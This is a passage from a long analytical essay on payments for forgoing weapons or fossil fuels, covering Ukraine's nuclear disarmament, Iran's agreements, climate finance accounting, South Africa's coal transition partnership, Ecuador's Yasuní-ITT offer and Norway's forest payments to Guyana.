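When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, and some 2,500 tactical warheads, for shorter-range weapons. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) gives a detailed history of how the warheads left Ukraine. Pifer, a former American diplomat, writes that some officials in the first Bush administration wanted Ukraine to keep its weapons as protection against Russia. Secretary of State James Baker overruled them because he wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union.

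Ukraine had sent all the tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992, before anyone had agreed to pay for them. Russia was then unwilling to compensate Ukraine for weapons Russia already had. Ukraine still had the strategic warheads, and its negotiators used them to reopen the question of compensation. Russia eventually agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, but promised this only in a private letter because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

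The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a statement on Ukraine's strategic warheads in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Russia would take the highly enriched uranium out of the warheads, dilute it and return an equivalent amount to Ukraine as fuel for power stations. Ukraine would ship the warheads at the same time as Russia shipped the fuel. The National Security Archive's *Trilateral Statement* (1994) sets out the first exchange, in which Ukraine would receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for at least 200 warheads within ten months. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to make the fuel, so the United States gave it a $60 million advance on uranium it already planned to buy from Russia. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, silos and bombers.

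Deseret News reported at the time that officials valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion. With the debt relief and the dismantling money, the package was worth roughly $1.6 billion. These sums covered the value of the material and the cost of removing it, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund covers the cost of converting a factory. They included nothing for the loss of a deterrent, which the security assurances were supposed to make up for. Ukraine received those assurances at a summit in Budapest in December 1994, when it joined the NPT.

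| What Ukraine was promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reactor fuel from Russia | Russia shipped it as the warheads left, with minor delays |
| Debt relief from Russia | The two sides settled a last dispute over it in May 1996 |
| American money for dismantling | Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001 with American help |
| Respect for its borders, and no use of force | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
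| Consultations if a dispute arose | Ukraine asked for them in March 2014, and Russia stayed away |

While the exchange lasted, either side could halt its shipments if the other stopped. The dispute over debt relief was settled because Ukraine still had warheads that Russia wanted. The last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996. Ukraine then had nothing left to withhold, although Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date.

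Ukrainian officials saw the danger and asked for a treaty with security guarantees, but the United States refused. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so American diplomats read a statement into the record that the word meant only "assurance" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to defend Ukraine, so they kept to the letter of the memorandum when Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022. Russia broke it, although Russian officials have argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons.

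The assurances had looked adequate for almost twenty years. According to a Brookings review for the deal's twentieth anniversary, Ukraine never invoked the memorandum in that time, even when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013 to keep Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union.

### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

How much Ukraine gave up depends on whether it could have turned the nuclear weapons it inherited into a working deterrent. According to both governments, a missile launch needed orders from the Russian command and from Ukraine's president. Russia had also removed the firing devices from warheads in storage. But in late 1993, American officials were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the warheads. They thought Ukraine might be able to gain sole control of the missiles, though they believed Russia was exaggerating the risk. Ukraine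 had built the SS-24, the more modern of the two missile types, in its own factories.

Keeping the weapons working would have been harder. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers told officials that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, that many would expire by the end of the 1990s, and that Ukraine had no test site and no way to make replacements. They put the cost of an independent force at billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, at a time when the economy was collapsing. The government never published these conclusions. Pifer suggests it was protecting its bargaining position, since the other side would have offered less if it had known how little Ukraine wanted to keep the weapons.

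The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nothing else would reliably hold off Russia. Russia's invasions have made his argument more popular, and in 2023 Clinton said he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to disarm. But keeping the weapons would have risked isolation from the West, and possibly a Russian attack while Ukraine was still trying to gain control of them. When President Kravchuk wavered two days before the signing, Clinton warned him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States. Ukraine gave up the chance to build a deterrent, at great cost and risk, from warheads and missiles it could not yet use independently. That chance was worth less than a ready arsenal, but probably much more than the price of the uranium.

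Libya later made a concession that it could not take back. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American aircraft flew out his centrifuges and bomb designs. In return Libya got relief from sanctions and diplomatic recognition. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Unlike Russia, NATO's members had not broken an agreement, because they had never promised to keep him in power. His nuclear programme had also been far from producing a bomb. North Korea's government nevertheless said that year that the West had disarmed Libya in order to attack it.

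### Iran's agreement of 2015

Iran's agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China was designed to deter cheating by either side. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds and shipped roughly 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed the first steps, the other countries lifted their nuclear sanctions, which let Iran sell oil freely and use tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. If Iran broke the terms, any of the other parties could bring back the UN sanctions without a new vote.

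Iran had no comparable protection. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in May 2018 President Trump withdrew from it and restored the American sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. European governments objected, but their companies left Iran anyway because they risked losing access to American banks and customers if they stayed. Clinton's deal with North Korea had also been vulnerable to a change of government.

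Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step, reaching 60 per cent enrichment in 2021. It had kept its surplus centrifuges in storage, and its engineers had kept their knowledge, so it could recover what it had given up much more easily than Ukraine could. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and the European parties brought back the UN sanctions that September.

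The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under inspection. The United States promised to end its sanctions, but the only immediate relief was a licence to sell oil until 21 August. The two sides had 60 days to settle everything else, including enrichment. Fighting resumed within two weeks, and in July Trump ended both the memorandum and the ceasefire, according to Annahar's *Why U.S.-Iran talks collapsed* (2026).

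The dispute has since centred on whether Iran will send its enriched uranium abroad, a concession it could not reverse. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*, and the United States wants it out of the country. Iran's security chief refuses to let any of it leave, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. Diluting the uranium inside Iran would be a compromise, since Iran could enrich it again if the United States stopped providing the agreed benefits, but only with working centrifuges and after some delay. American negotiators worry that Iran could do this after receiving the benefits. Iran also wants its benefits first. In October it asked for an end to the American naval blockade, sanctions waivers and the release of frozen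 assets in return for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026).

Neither side can now verify much of what it would give or receive in a deal. On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). A week later the talks had stalled over the uranium, and mediators warned that they could not rule out more fighting (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute,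 mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)).

### Offers backed by threats

American governments have also tried to stop countries from making nuclear fuel while those countries still had little of a programme to give up. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, studied four attempts from the 1970s, and only the one in South Korea clearly succeeded.

In 1975 South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to stop helping its civilian nuclear programme and, more seriously, to withdraw American troops. South Korea cancelled the purchase within the year. The threat was believable because the United States had recently announced that it was cutting its forces there from 63,000 to 42,000. The main inducement was continued American protection, which South Korea valued more than any reactor.

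In August 1976 the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up a similar French plant, but Pakistan refused. It had lost a war to India in 1971 and seen India test a nuclear device in 1974, and it no longer trusted the United States to defend it. The Americans held back the aircraft but continued other military aid, so Pakistan lost little by refusing. France cancelled the plant in 1978 under American pressure, and Pakistan enriched uranium instead. President Carter cut off aid, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 he needed Pakistan's help and offered $400 million. Pakistan rejected this as too small, then got more from the Reagan administration while keeping its nuclear programme.

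The United States did not always have leverage over its close allies. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, disliked the sale but did not raise it in their meetings with the German chancellor, because they needed West Germany's support on other matters. They secured only inspections. The German enrichment technology worked badly, and Brazil later mastered enrichment through its own secret programme.

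The United States offered the Shah of Iran, then an American ally, a reprocessing plant under multinational ownership, and later offered to buy back used fuel. His negotiators rejected both offers, and could point to France and West Germany as other suppliers. They became more flexible after Carter came to office promising stricter controls and Congress barred aid to countries that imported reprocessing technology. In 1978 they initialled an agreement that ruled out reprocessing American fuel in Iran, but the revolution came before the two countries signed it.

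Cleary concludes that countries gave up fuel-making when they considered their relationship with the United States vital and believed they were about to lose it. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and South Korea was unusually dependent on the United States. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 without any such threat, in return for American nuclear cooperation. It had no fuel-making plants and could buy fuel abroad, so it gave up little. The United States also promised that if it later offered another Middle Eastern country better terms, the Emirates could ask for the same ones.

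## Climate finance for developing countries

Most members of the NPT did not want the nuclear weapons they agreed to forgo, but every country wants electricity. Almost every rich country grew rich by burning coal, oil or gas, and poorer countries are still doing the same. Vietnam's electricity use rose twelvefold between 2000 and 2025, and coal still generates nearly half of its power, according to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026).

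Solar and wind power are now cheap substitutes for coal, but most of their cost is upfront, and poor countries pay high interest. Suppose a solar plant costs $1 million, all of it borrowed, and produces 1,750 megawatt-hours a year for 25 years. Repaying the loan over that period costs about $37 per megawatt-hour at 4 per cent interest and about $73 at 12 per cent. The same plant can therefore be cheaper than coal in Germany but more expensive than coal in Zambia, so the benefit a country gives up by restricting coal depends a good deal on its borrowing costs.

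### The terms of the 1992 convention

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) set no limits on developing countries' emissions. In it, rich countries promised these countries "new and additional" money for the "agreed full incremental costs" of climate measures. Under the convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" rich countries providing the promised finance and technology.

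Governments put similar wording on incremental costs into the Montreal Protocol two years before the climate convention, and the protocol's fund applies it factory by factory. But most climate finance does not go through the convention's funds, and governments have never agreed on how to calculate the incremental cost of a whole energy system.

At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020. Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, announced the promise during the conference to rescue the failing talks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks the money at donors' request, says the promise applied "in the context of meaningful mitigation action", meaning cuts in emissions. Nobody specified how large a cut the $100 billion was supposed to buy.

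Rich countries missed the 2020 deadline for their $100 billion climate finance target, reporting $83.3 billion for that year. They passed $100 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The latest figure is $136.7 billion for 2024, and data for 2025 will not be available before 2027.

### Loans, relabelled aid and private money

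The 2024 total consists of $101.6 billion in public money, $30.5 billion in private money and $4.6 billion in export credits, which help companies in rich countries sell equipment abroad. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that loans made up 67 per cent of the public money, down from 73 per cent in 2023. Official totals count a loan at its face value, although the borrower has to pay it back.

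Suppose a donor lends $100 million for ten years at 2 per cent interest, when it could have earned 5 per cent on a loan of similar risk. The repayments are worth about $77 million today, so the loan includes a gift of about $23 million. A loan at 5 per cent would include no gift, but both loans add $100 million to the official climate finance total.

The charity Oxfam counts only the gift, and it discounts projects that have little to do with climate. If climate was a secondary aim of the project in the example, Oxfam would count at most half of the $23 million and perhaps as little as 30 per cent. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) gives Oxfam's results for 2023 and 2024, and Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) gives the 2022 estimate.

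| Year | OECD total | Oxfam estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $31–42.5 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $32.5–44.5 billion |

Most of the gap comes from how loans are treated. It is widest for the development banks, such as the World Bank. According to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, these banks provided 90 per cent of their climate finance as loans, and only about a quarter of those loans were on easy terms. By contrast, Argus Media reports that about three-quarters of the loans governments made directly were on easy terms.

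Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures follow the agreed rules. Their estimate measures what the money costs the donor, which can be less than it is worth to the recipient. A country that would otherwise borrow at 10 per cent saves about $31 million on a ten-year loan of $100 million at 5 per cent, even though the loan costs the lender nothing. If every public loan in 2024 had saved its borrower the same share of the amount lent, loans and grants together would have been worth about $50 billion, which is more than Oxfam's figure but far below the official one. The value to the recipient is the better measure of whether the money could persuade a country to accept limits.

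The "new and additional" commitment has been hard to enforce because governments never agreed on a baseline for ordinary aid. Most direct government climate finance comes from aid budgets. In 2023 Britain began counting a fixed share of its aid to the most vulnerable countries as climate finance, along with some of its payments to development banks. Its aid watchdog calculated that such changes added about £1.7 billion to the five-year total without any new spending. Reuters found in the same year that Japan had counted loans for a coal-fired power station in Bangladesh as climate finance.

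Private money raises the same problem. The official total includes private investment that public money "mobilised", for example when a development bank guarantees part of a wind farm's debt. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* explains that investments without public backing do not count, and that the rules divide the credit when several public lenders take part. Dividing the credit prevents double counting, but it does not show that the investor would have stayed away without the guarantee.

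### What the money is for

Nearly two-thirds of this climate finance goes to mitigation, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). A quarter goes to adaptation, such as sea walls and hardier crops, and the rest serves both purposes. Only the mitigation money could be a payment for restraint. Oxfam estimates that at most 19 per cent of the reported mitigation money, or about $17 billion, amounted to a gift in 2024.

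Climate finance seldom pays countries directly to limit their use of fossil fuels. A loan for a solar farm obliges the borrower to build the farm, but not to burn less coal. Where demand for electricity is growing fast, the solar farm may add to the country's coal plants rather than replace any of them, and the lender has no claim if that happens.

Adaptation money helps a country live with warming that others have mostly caused, and the country would want the money even if it had promised nothing about its own emissions. The money could still work as a side payment by giving poor countries a reason to stay in the treaty, but the sums are small for that purpose too. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that even tripling them would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs (Global Issues' *COP31* (2026)).

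Loss and damage funding is for harm that has already happened. Rich countries resisted a fund for decades because they feared unlimited liability, but governments agreed to set one up in 2022. The decision that accompanied the 2015 Paris Agreement rules out using the agreement's article on loss and damage as a basis for compensation claims. The amounts so far are small compared with the damage. Nepal's claim for $20 million equals 0.7 per cent of the cost of its floods, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

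Many developing countries see climate finance as a debt owed to them for past emissions, not as payment for something they are selling, and they hold that a debtor cannot attach conditions to repayment. Mohamed Adow, who directs the Nairobi think tank Power Shift Africa, told Free Malaysia Today that the least responsible countries "are being asked to take on debt to survive". Donors see the money as voluntary support for projects they approve of. Neither view leads to a contract in which donors pay a stated sum for a stated cut in emissions.

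### Pledges that depend on finance

Under the Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target, and more than a hundred developing countries have made part of theirs conditional on outside help. The conditional parts resemble offers to sell emissions cuts. In 2022, Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions to about 1.95 billion tonnes on its own, or 1.63 billion with enough support. The support would buy an additional cut of about 320 million tonnes in 2030.

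But Indonesia's target does not specify who would provide the help, and no institution decides whether the help has been enough. Indonesia also chose the baseline, a forecast that its emissions would otherwise more than double between 2010 and 2030, to 2.87 billion tonnes. Its unconditional promise to cut emissions 32 per cent below that forecast would still let them rise by almost half from their 2010 level.

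The conditions a country attaches to a climate pledge can be a poor guide to what it will do. India, for example, pledged that half of its electricity-generating capacity would be non-fossil by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and low-cost international finance. It reached that share in 2025, mainly because of cheap solar panels and its own auctions. Donors never had to settle whether they had met the condition.

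Researchers disagree on whether climate finance lowers emissions. Bhattacharyya, Intartaglia and McKay compared countries over several decades and found no systematic effect (*Does energy-related aid affect emissions?*, 2018). Carfora and Scandurra found that climate funds did help recipients replace fossil fuels (*The impact of climate funds on economic growth and their role in substituting fossil energy sources*, 2019). Governments that already want to cut emissions are likely to apply for more money, so a simple comparison could credit the money with cuts they would have made anyway. An effect would also be hard to detect because the sums are small. The official total for developing countries was about 7 per cent of global climate spending, which Thwaites reports reached $2 trillion in 2024.

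### South Africa's coal stations

The nearest thing to a purchase is the Just Energy Transition Partnership that South Africa announced with France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union in November 2021. The partners offered $8.5 billion over three to five years to help the country move away from coal. In their joint declaration, South Africa and its partners said they expected this to prevent up to 1 to 1.5 billion tonnes of emissions over 20 years, or about $6 to $9 a tonne.

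South Africa was a promising place to start. Its coal stations were about 40 years old on average, so closing them early would give up fewer years of output than closing new ones. Csanadi and Helmeci (2025) explain in *The Just Energy Transition Partnership Crossroads* that the idea also came from a South African think tank, Meridian Economics. Meridian had calculated that the country could avoid a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for less than the market price of carbon.

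The low price per tonne is misleading because South Africa has to repay most of the money. After more donors joined, the pledges reached $13.8 billion, including $820 million (6 per cent) in grants, according to Mining Weekly's *South Africa confirms US withdrawal of $1.5bn Just Energy Transition Partnership pledge*. About half of the package is loans on easy terms. Most of Spain's contribution is $1.89 billion in export credits. South Africa's own plan put the cost of the transition at more than $98 billion by 2027, so the partners were offering about an eighth of it.

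Eskom, the state electricity company, closed the Komati station in October 2022. The World Bank arranged $497 million to convert the site to solar, wind and batteries and to help the workers, but only $10 million of this was a grant. Three more stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, were due to close by about 2027. But Eskom's other plants broke down so often that the country had power cuts on most days of 2023. Shutting a working station during the power cuts would have cost far more in lost production than expected in 2021, and the offer did not rise. Eskom postponed the three closures to 2030.

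One of the lenders, the Climate Investment Funds, had planned to support those closures with $500 million. In 2025 it approved a revised plan that accepted the delay. Further delays now look likely, and Eskom has obtained limited exemptions from air-pollution standards for eight coal stations (Creamer 2026, *Eskom flags further coal-closure delays ahead of official update*). In August 2026 the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, said the exit from coal would not follow foreign agendas. Coal still supplied about 83 per cent of the country's electricity (Ncube 2026, *South Africa's Ramokgopa Says Coal Exit Won't Follow Foreign Agendas*). Eskom's coal contracts, which a campaign group published in November, could tie it to coal beyond 2030 (Scher 2026, *Behind Eskom’s coal contracts lie costly commitments*).

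When the United States left the partnership in early 2025, South Africa lost $56 million in American grants and about $1 billion in possible commercial investment, according to Megatrends Afrika's *A Global Shake-Up in Climate Finance*. Eskom had already postponed the closures by then, so the withdrawal does not explain the delays. Other donors made up most of the loss. Pledges were back to $13.7 billion by December 2025, according to the UK government's *IPG Spending Progress Update* (2025), but only about $3.8 billion had been allocated to projects. Neil Cole, who manages financing for the programme, blames a lack of well-prepared projects rather than a lack of capital (Polity's *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance* (2026)).

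Little of the money depends on coal closures. In July 2026 the African Development Bank approved a $400 million loan, guaranteed by Britain as part of its contribution, for towns in the main coal province. Engineering News' *UK backs $400m AfDB loan for South Africa climate push* (2026) reports that the bank will pay it out as the towns meet targets for water and electricity services, a form of results-based payment. These services may make it easier for the region to live without coal, but the towns can meet every target while the coal stations keep running. New clean power does not guarantee closures either. SAnews' *Just Energy Transition gathering pace and creating opportunity* (2026) reports that the first phase of a large wind farm that opened in the same province in 2026 supplies a company's coal mines.

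Indonesia and Vietnam signed larger deals in 2022, worth $20 billion and $15.5 billion, but private banks were supposed to provide half of each. Csanadi and Helmeci calculate that only a third of the public money for Vietnam is in loans on easy terms, compared with 60 per cent for Indonesia. Grants are below 5 per cent in both. Indonesia's coal plants are only about ten years old, so their owners would lose decades of income by closing them. In December 2025 the government dropped its plan to retire Cirebon-1, the plant meant to show how early closure could work. The United States left both deals in 2025, though Indonesia said its total, by then $21.6 billion, was unchanged (Free Malaysia Today's *S. Africa, Indonesia say US withdrawing from climate finance deal* (2025)). India discussed a partnership but never agreed to one.

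### The $300 billion goal

At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, governments agreed on a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead". They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. The $300 billion goal is in practice less than three times the earlier $100 billion goal, because more development-bank lending can count towards it. Only the share of that lending that the OECD attributed to rich countries counted towards the old goal, whereas all of it can count towards the new one. Under the new rule, the 2024 total would have been about $164 billion instead of $136.7 billion.

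Rich countries have since been cutting back. Development aid fell by 23.3 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). Most governments' climate pledges expired that year, and by November 2026 only five countries had made new ones covering several years. Gabbatiss calculates in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026) that current pledges of public money total $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Germany, France and Japan may still announce more, so actual spending will probably fall by less than pledges have.

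The United States is not expected to make a new pledge. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the country would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which takes a year from formal notice. Once outside the convention, the United States would have no obligation to provide finance under it, so the other donors would have to pay more or lower their goals.

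The last two annual conferences did little to fill the gap. In Belém in 2025, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035, although the poorest countries had wanted this by 2030. They also removed the baseline year from the text, so it is not entirely clear what sum they mean to triple (Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*). The target is usually read as $120 billion a year, but governments could not agree on that figure in Antalya in November 2026. The Adaptation Fund, which makes grants to vulnerable countries, raised $135 million in Belém against a yearly target of $300 million (IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*).

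The Antalya conference ended without an overall agreement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which contained no clear commitment on fossil fuels or more finance, according to Carbon Brief. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. The EU was asking for a commitment on fossil fuels when rich countries had little new money to offer in return.

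### A charge at the border

The Paris Agreement has no trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's. Its compliance committee may not punish countries, and a country that leaves loses no access to markets or fuel. The United States faced no penalty under the treaty when it withdrew. X in the acceptance condition is close to zero, so payment and a country's own interest must be enough to persuade it to take part.

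The EU has introduced a partial substitute, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has charged importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity a carbon price similar to the one European producers pay. If making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, no more than the EU's benchmark, and the European price is €80 a tonne, the full charge is €160. The EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws free permits from its own producers, so the importer owes about €4 for 2026 and the full €160 from 2034. If the exporting country already charges €30 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer can deduct €60.

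The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, since they keep the revenue instead of letting the EU collect it. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. The charge also avoids some of the measurement problem that Barrett saw in a climate trade ban, because it covers only a few basic materials.

The charge is still weak as a threat of exclusion. It depends on how a product was made rather than on whether its country belongs to the Paris Agreement, so joining brings no exemption and leaving brings no penalty. It also does not apply to the power that countries use at home. For steel and aluminium, it counts only emissions at the factory, not those from the power station that supplies the factory. A South African smelter running on coal power would pay no more than one running on solar, so the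 charge gives Eskom little reason to close a coal station.

Developing countries object that the charge is a trade measure the EU imposed without their consent, and they repeated this objection in Antalya. The complaint has force on grounds of fairness, because the charge imposes a cost on poorer exporters while rich countries are cutting the finance they promised. The EU's regulation does not require it to return the revenue to the countries that pay, but doing so could answer part of the complaint and would combine a threat with a payment, as the Montreal Protocol did.

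## Payments to leave oil in the ground and forests standing

Payments to leave oil in the ground or forests standing are the form of climate finance that comes closest to covering the benefit a country gives up, because the country can estimate the lost income in advance. Most climate finance instead helps a country build something, whether or not it burns less coal afterwards.

### Ecuador's oil

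In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries covered half of the lost income. The plan became known as Yasuní-ITT, after the three neighbouring fields that hold the oil, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which ran the trust fund for contributions, estimated that Ecuador would forgo more than $7.2 billion in income. Correa asked for at least $3.6 billion, according to a case study from the Convention on Biological Diversity.

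The $3.6 billion payment comes to about $4.25 a barrel. UNDP estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which puts the price at about $9 a tonne. The price per tonne actually avoided would have been higher, because other producers would have replaced some of the oil. The payment (P) was half the forgone benefit (B), and Ecuador faced no threat of exclusion, so under the acceptance condition it was in effect valuing the untouched park at the other $3.6 billion.

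Contributors would receive Yasuní Guarantee Certificates. According to the Global Policy Forum, these paid no interest and never expired, and Ecuador would redeem them only if it started producing oil from the fields. If a government had given $100 million in 2011 and Ecuador had started production in 2031, the $100 million refund would have been worth only $38 million in 2011 terms, at 5 per cent interest. The contributor would also have had to collect it from a government that had just broken its promise to leave the oil in the ground. Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010) describes Ecuador's plan to sell certificates to companies as well, but no carbon market accepted them in place of credits.

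By August 2013 the funds had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the target, and the fundraising team had spent $7.3 million. Correa then withdrew the offer and decided to drill. Oil prices had risen since 2007, and his government now valued the oil at about $18 billion, so the full $3.6 billion would have covered only a fifth of it.

### Why donors did not pay

Free-riding among donors is the simplest explanation for why no government offered Ecuador a sum comparable to Norway's forest pledges, though it can't be the only one. Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion in 2008 for protecting its forests, and Guyana up to $250 million in 2009, without waiting for other donors.

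Donors also worried that other oil producers would make the same demand. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute partly for this reason, although the German parliament had backed the idea. The world has at least 1.5 trillion barrels of proven reserves, and paying Ecuador's price to leave them all in the ground would cost more than $6 trillion. The precedent may have been especially unwelcome in Norway, which exports oil.

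Donors also could not be sure that Ecuador would keep its promise. Correa's government kept preparing to drill while it was raising money, and in December 2008 it had chosen to default on some of its foreign bonds. Even a donor who trusted Correa had to trust every later president too, because the oil would still be in the ground.

This doubt probably hurt Ecuador's offer the most. Norway's forest agreements paid only after a year's results were in, whereas Ecuador wanted contributions first and offered a refund if it later drilled. But we can't tell from one failed offer how much each of the three explanations mattered, and a donor that feared similar requests from other countries would have refused better terms too.

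### The vote to stop drilling

Drilling began in 2016. In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted to close the oil block, by more than 5.2 million votes to 3.6 million, according to Mongabay (2023). Nobody abroad was paying them to do so. The constitutional court gave the government a year to close it, but the government asked for at least five years and five months more (ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon*).

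The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to close the block by March 2026 to protect two Indigenous groups who live there in isolation. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the block was still producing about 44,000 barrels a day in the first half of 2025. At $60 a barrel, that oil is worth about $960 million a year before costs. The $13 million Ecuador had raised equals five days' output.

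In May 2026 the president of the Waorani people, whose territory overlaps the park, told Mongabay (2026) that the government had shut only 10 of the block's 247 wells. Extraction was still going on three years after the vote, according to Amnesty International USA's *Ecuador* (2026). The vote suggests that Ecuadorians put a high value on the park, but the voters did not have to replace the oil revenue in the budget.

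### Norway's payments to Guyana

Norway's agreement with Guyana was an early test of REDD+, a UN-backed approach in which rich countries pay tropical countries for reducing deforestation. About 85 per cent of Guyana's original forest was still standing, and small gold mines caused most of the clearing. Norway first helped Guyana set up a monitoring system, then checked the figures before each payment.

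Norway's agreement with Guyana limited payments in two ways. Norway calculated them from a reference level of 0.275 per cent of the forest cleared a year, according to REDD-Monitor (2019), a website critical of such schemes. This was halfway between Guyana's own past rate of 0.03 per cent and an average of 0.52 per cent for developing countries. But payments shrank once clearing rose above 0.056 per cent, Guyana's rate in 2010, and stopped at 0.1 per cent (Mongabay, 2019).

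The price was $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose Guyana cleared 0.05 per cent of its 18 million hectares of forest in a year:

| Reference level | Clearing at that level | Hectares credited | Payment at 367 tonnes a hectare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.275% | 49,500 hectares | 40,500 | $74 million |
| 0.056% | 10,080 hectares | 1,080 | $2 million |

The $250 million ceiling kept payments below what the formula allowed, but almost all of the money still depended on assuming that Guyana would otherwise have cleared its forest several times faster than it ever had.

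The baseline was generous because one made only from past clearing pays most to the countries that have cleared the most, and Guyana would have earned almost nothing for having left its forest alone. But a forecast of future clearing is easy to inflate. The consultancy McKinsey had assumed that Guyana would clear all available forest outside protected areas and Indigenous land, and the government used McKinsey's model to put the forgone benefit at about $580 million a year. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* calls this an extreme example that justifies fears of "hot air" and might amount to environmental blackmail.

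Guyana has continued to have trouble with its figures. In 2025 it cut the headline numbers in its national reference levels by more than half after a UN technical assessment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Revised Guyana forest baselines show lower emissions, less removals after UN assessment* (2025).

### What happened when the payments ended

Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, tested the agreement without relying on its reference level. To estimate what would have happened in Guyana without Norway's money, they built a "synthetic Guyana" from satellite data on other countries with large forests and little clearing, including Suriname and Gabon, and from figures on mining profits, farming and population.

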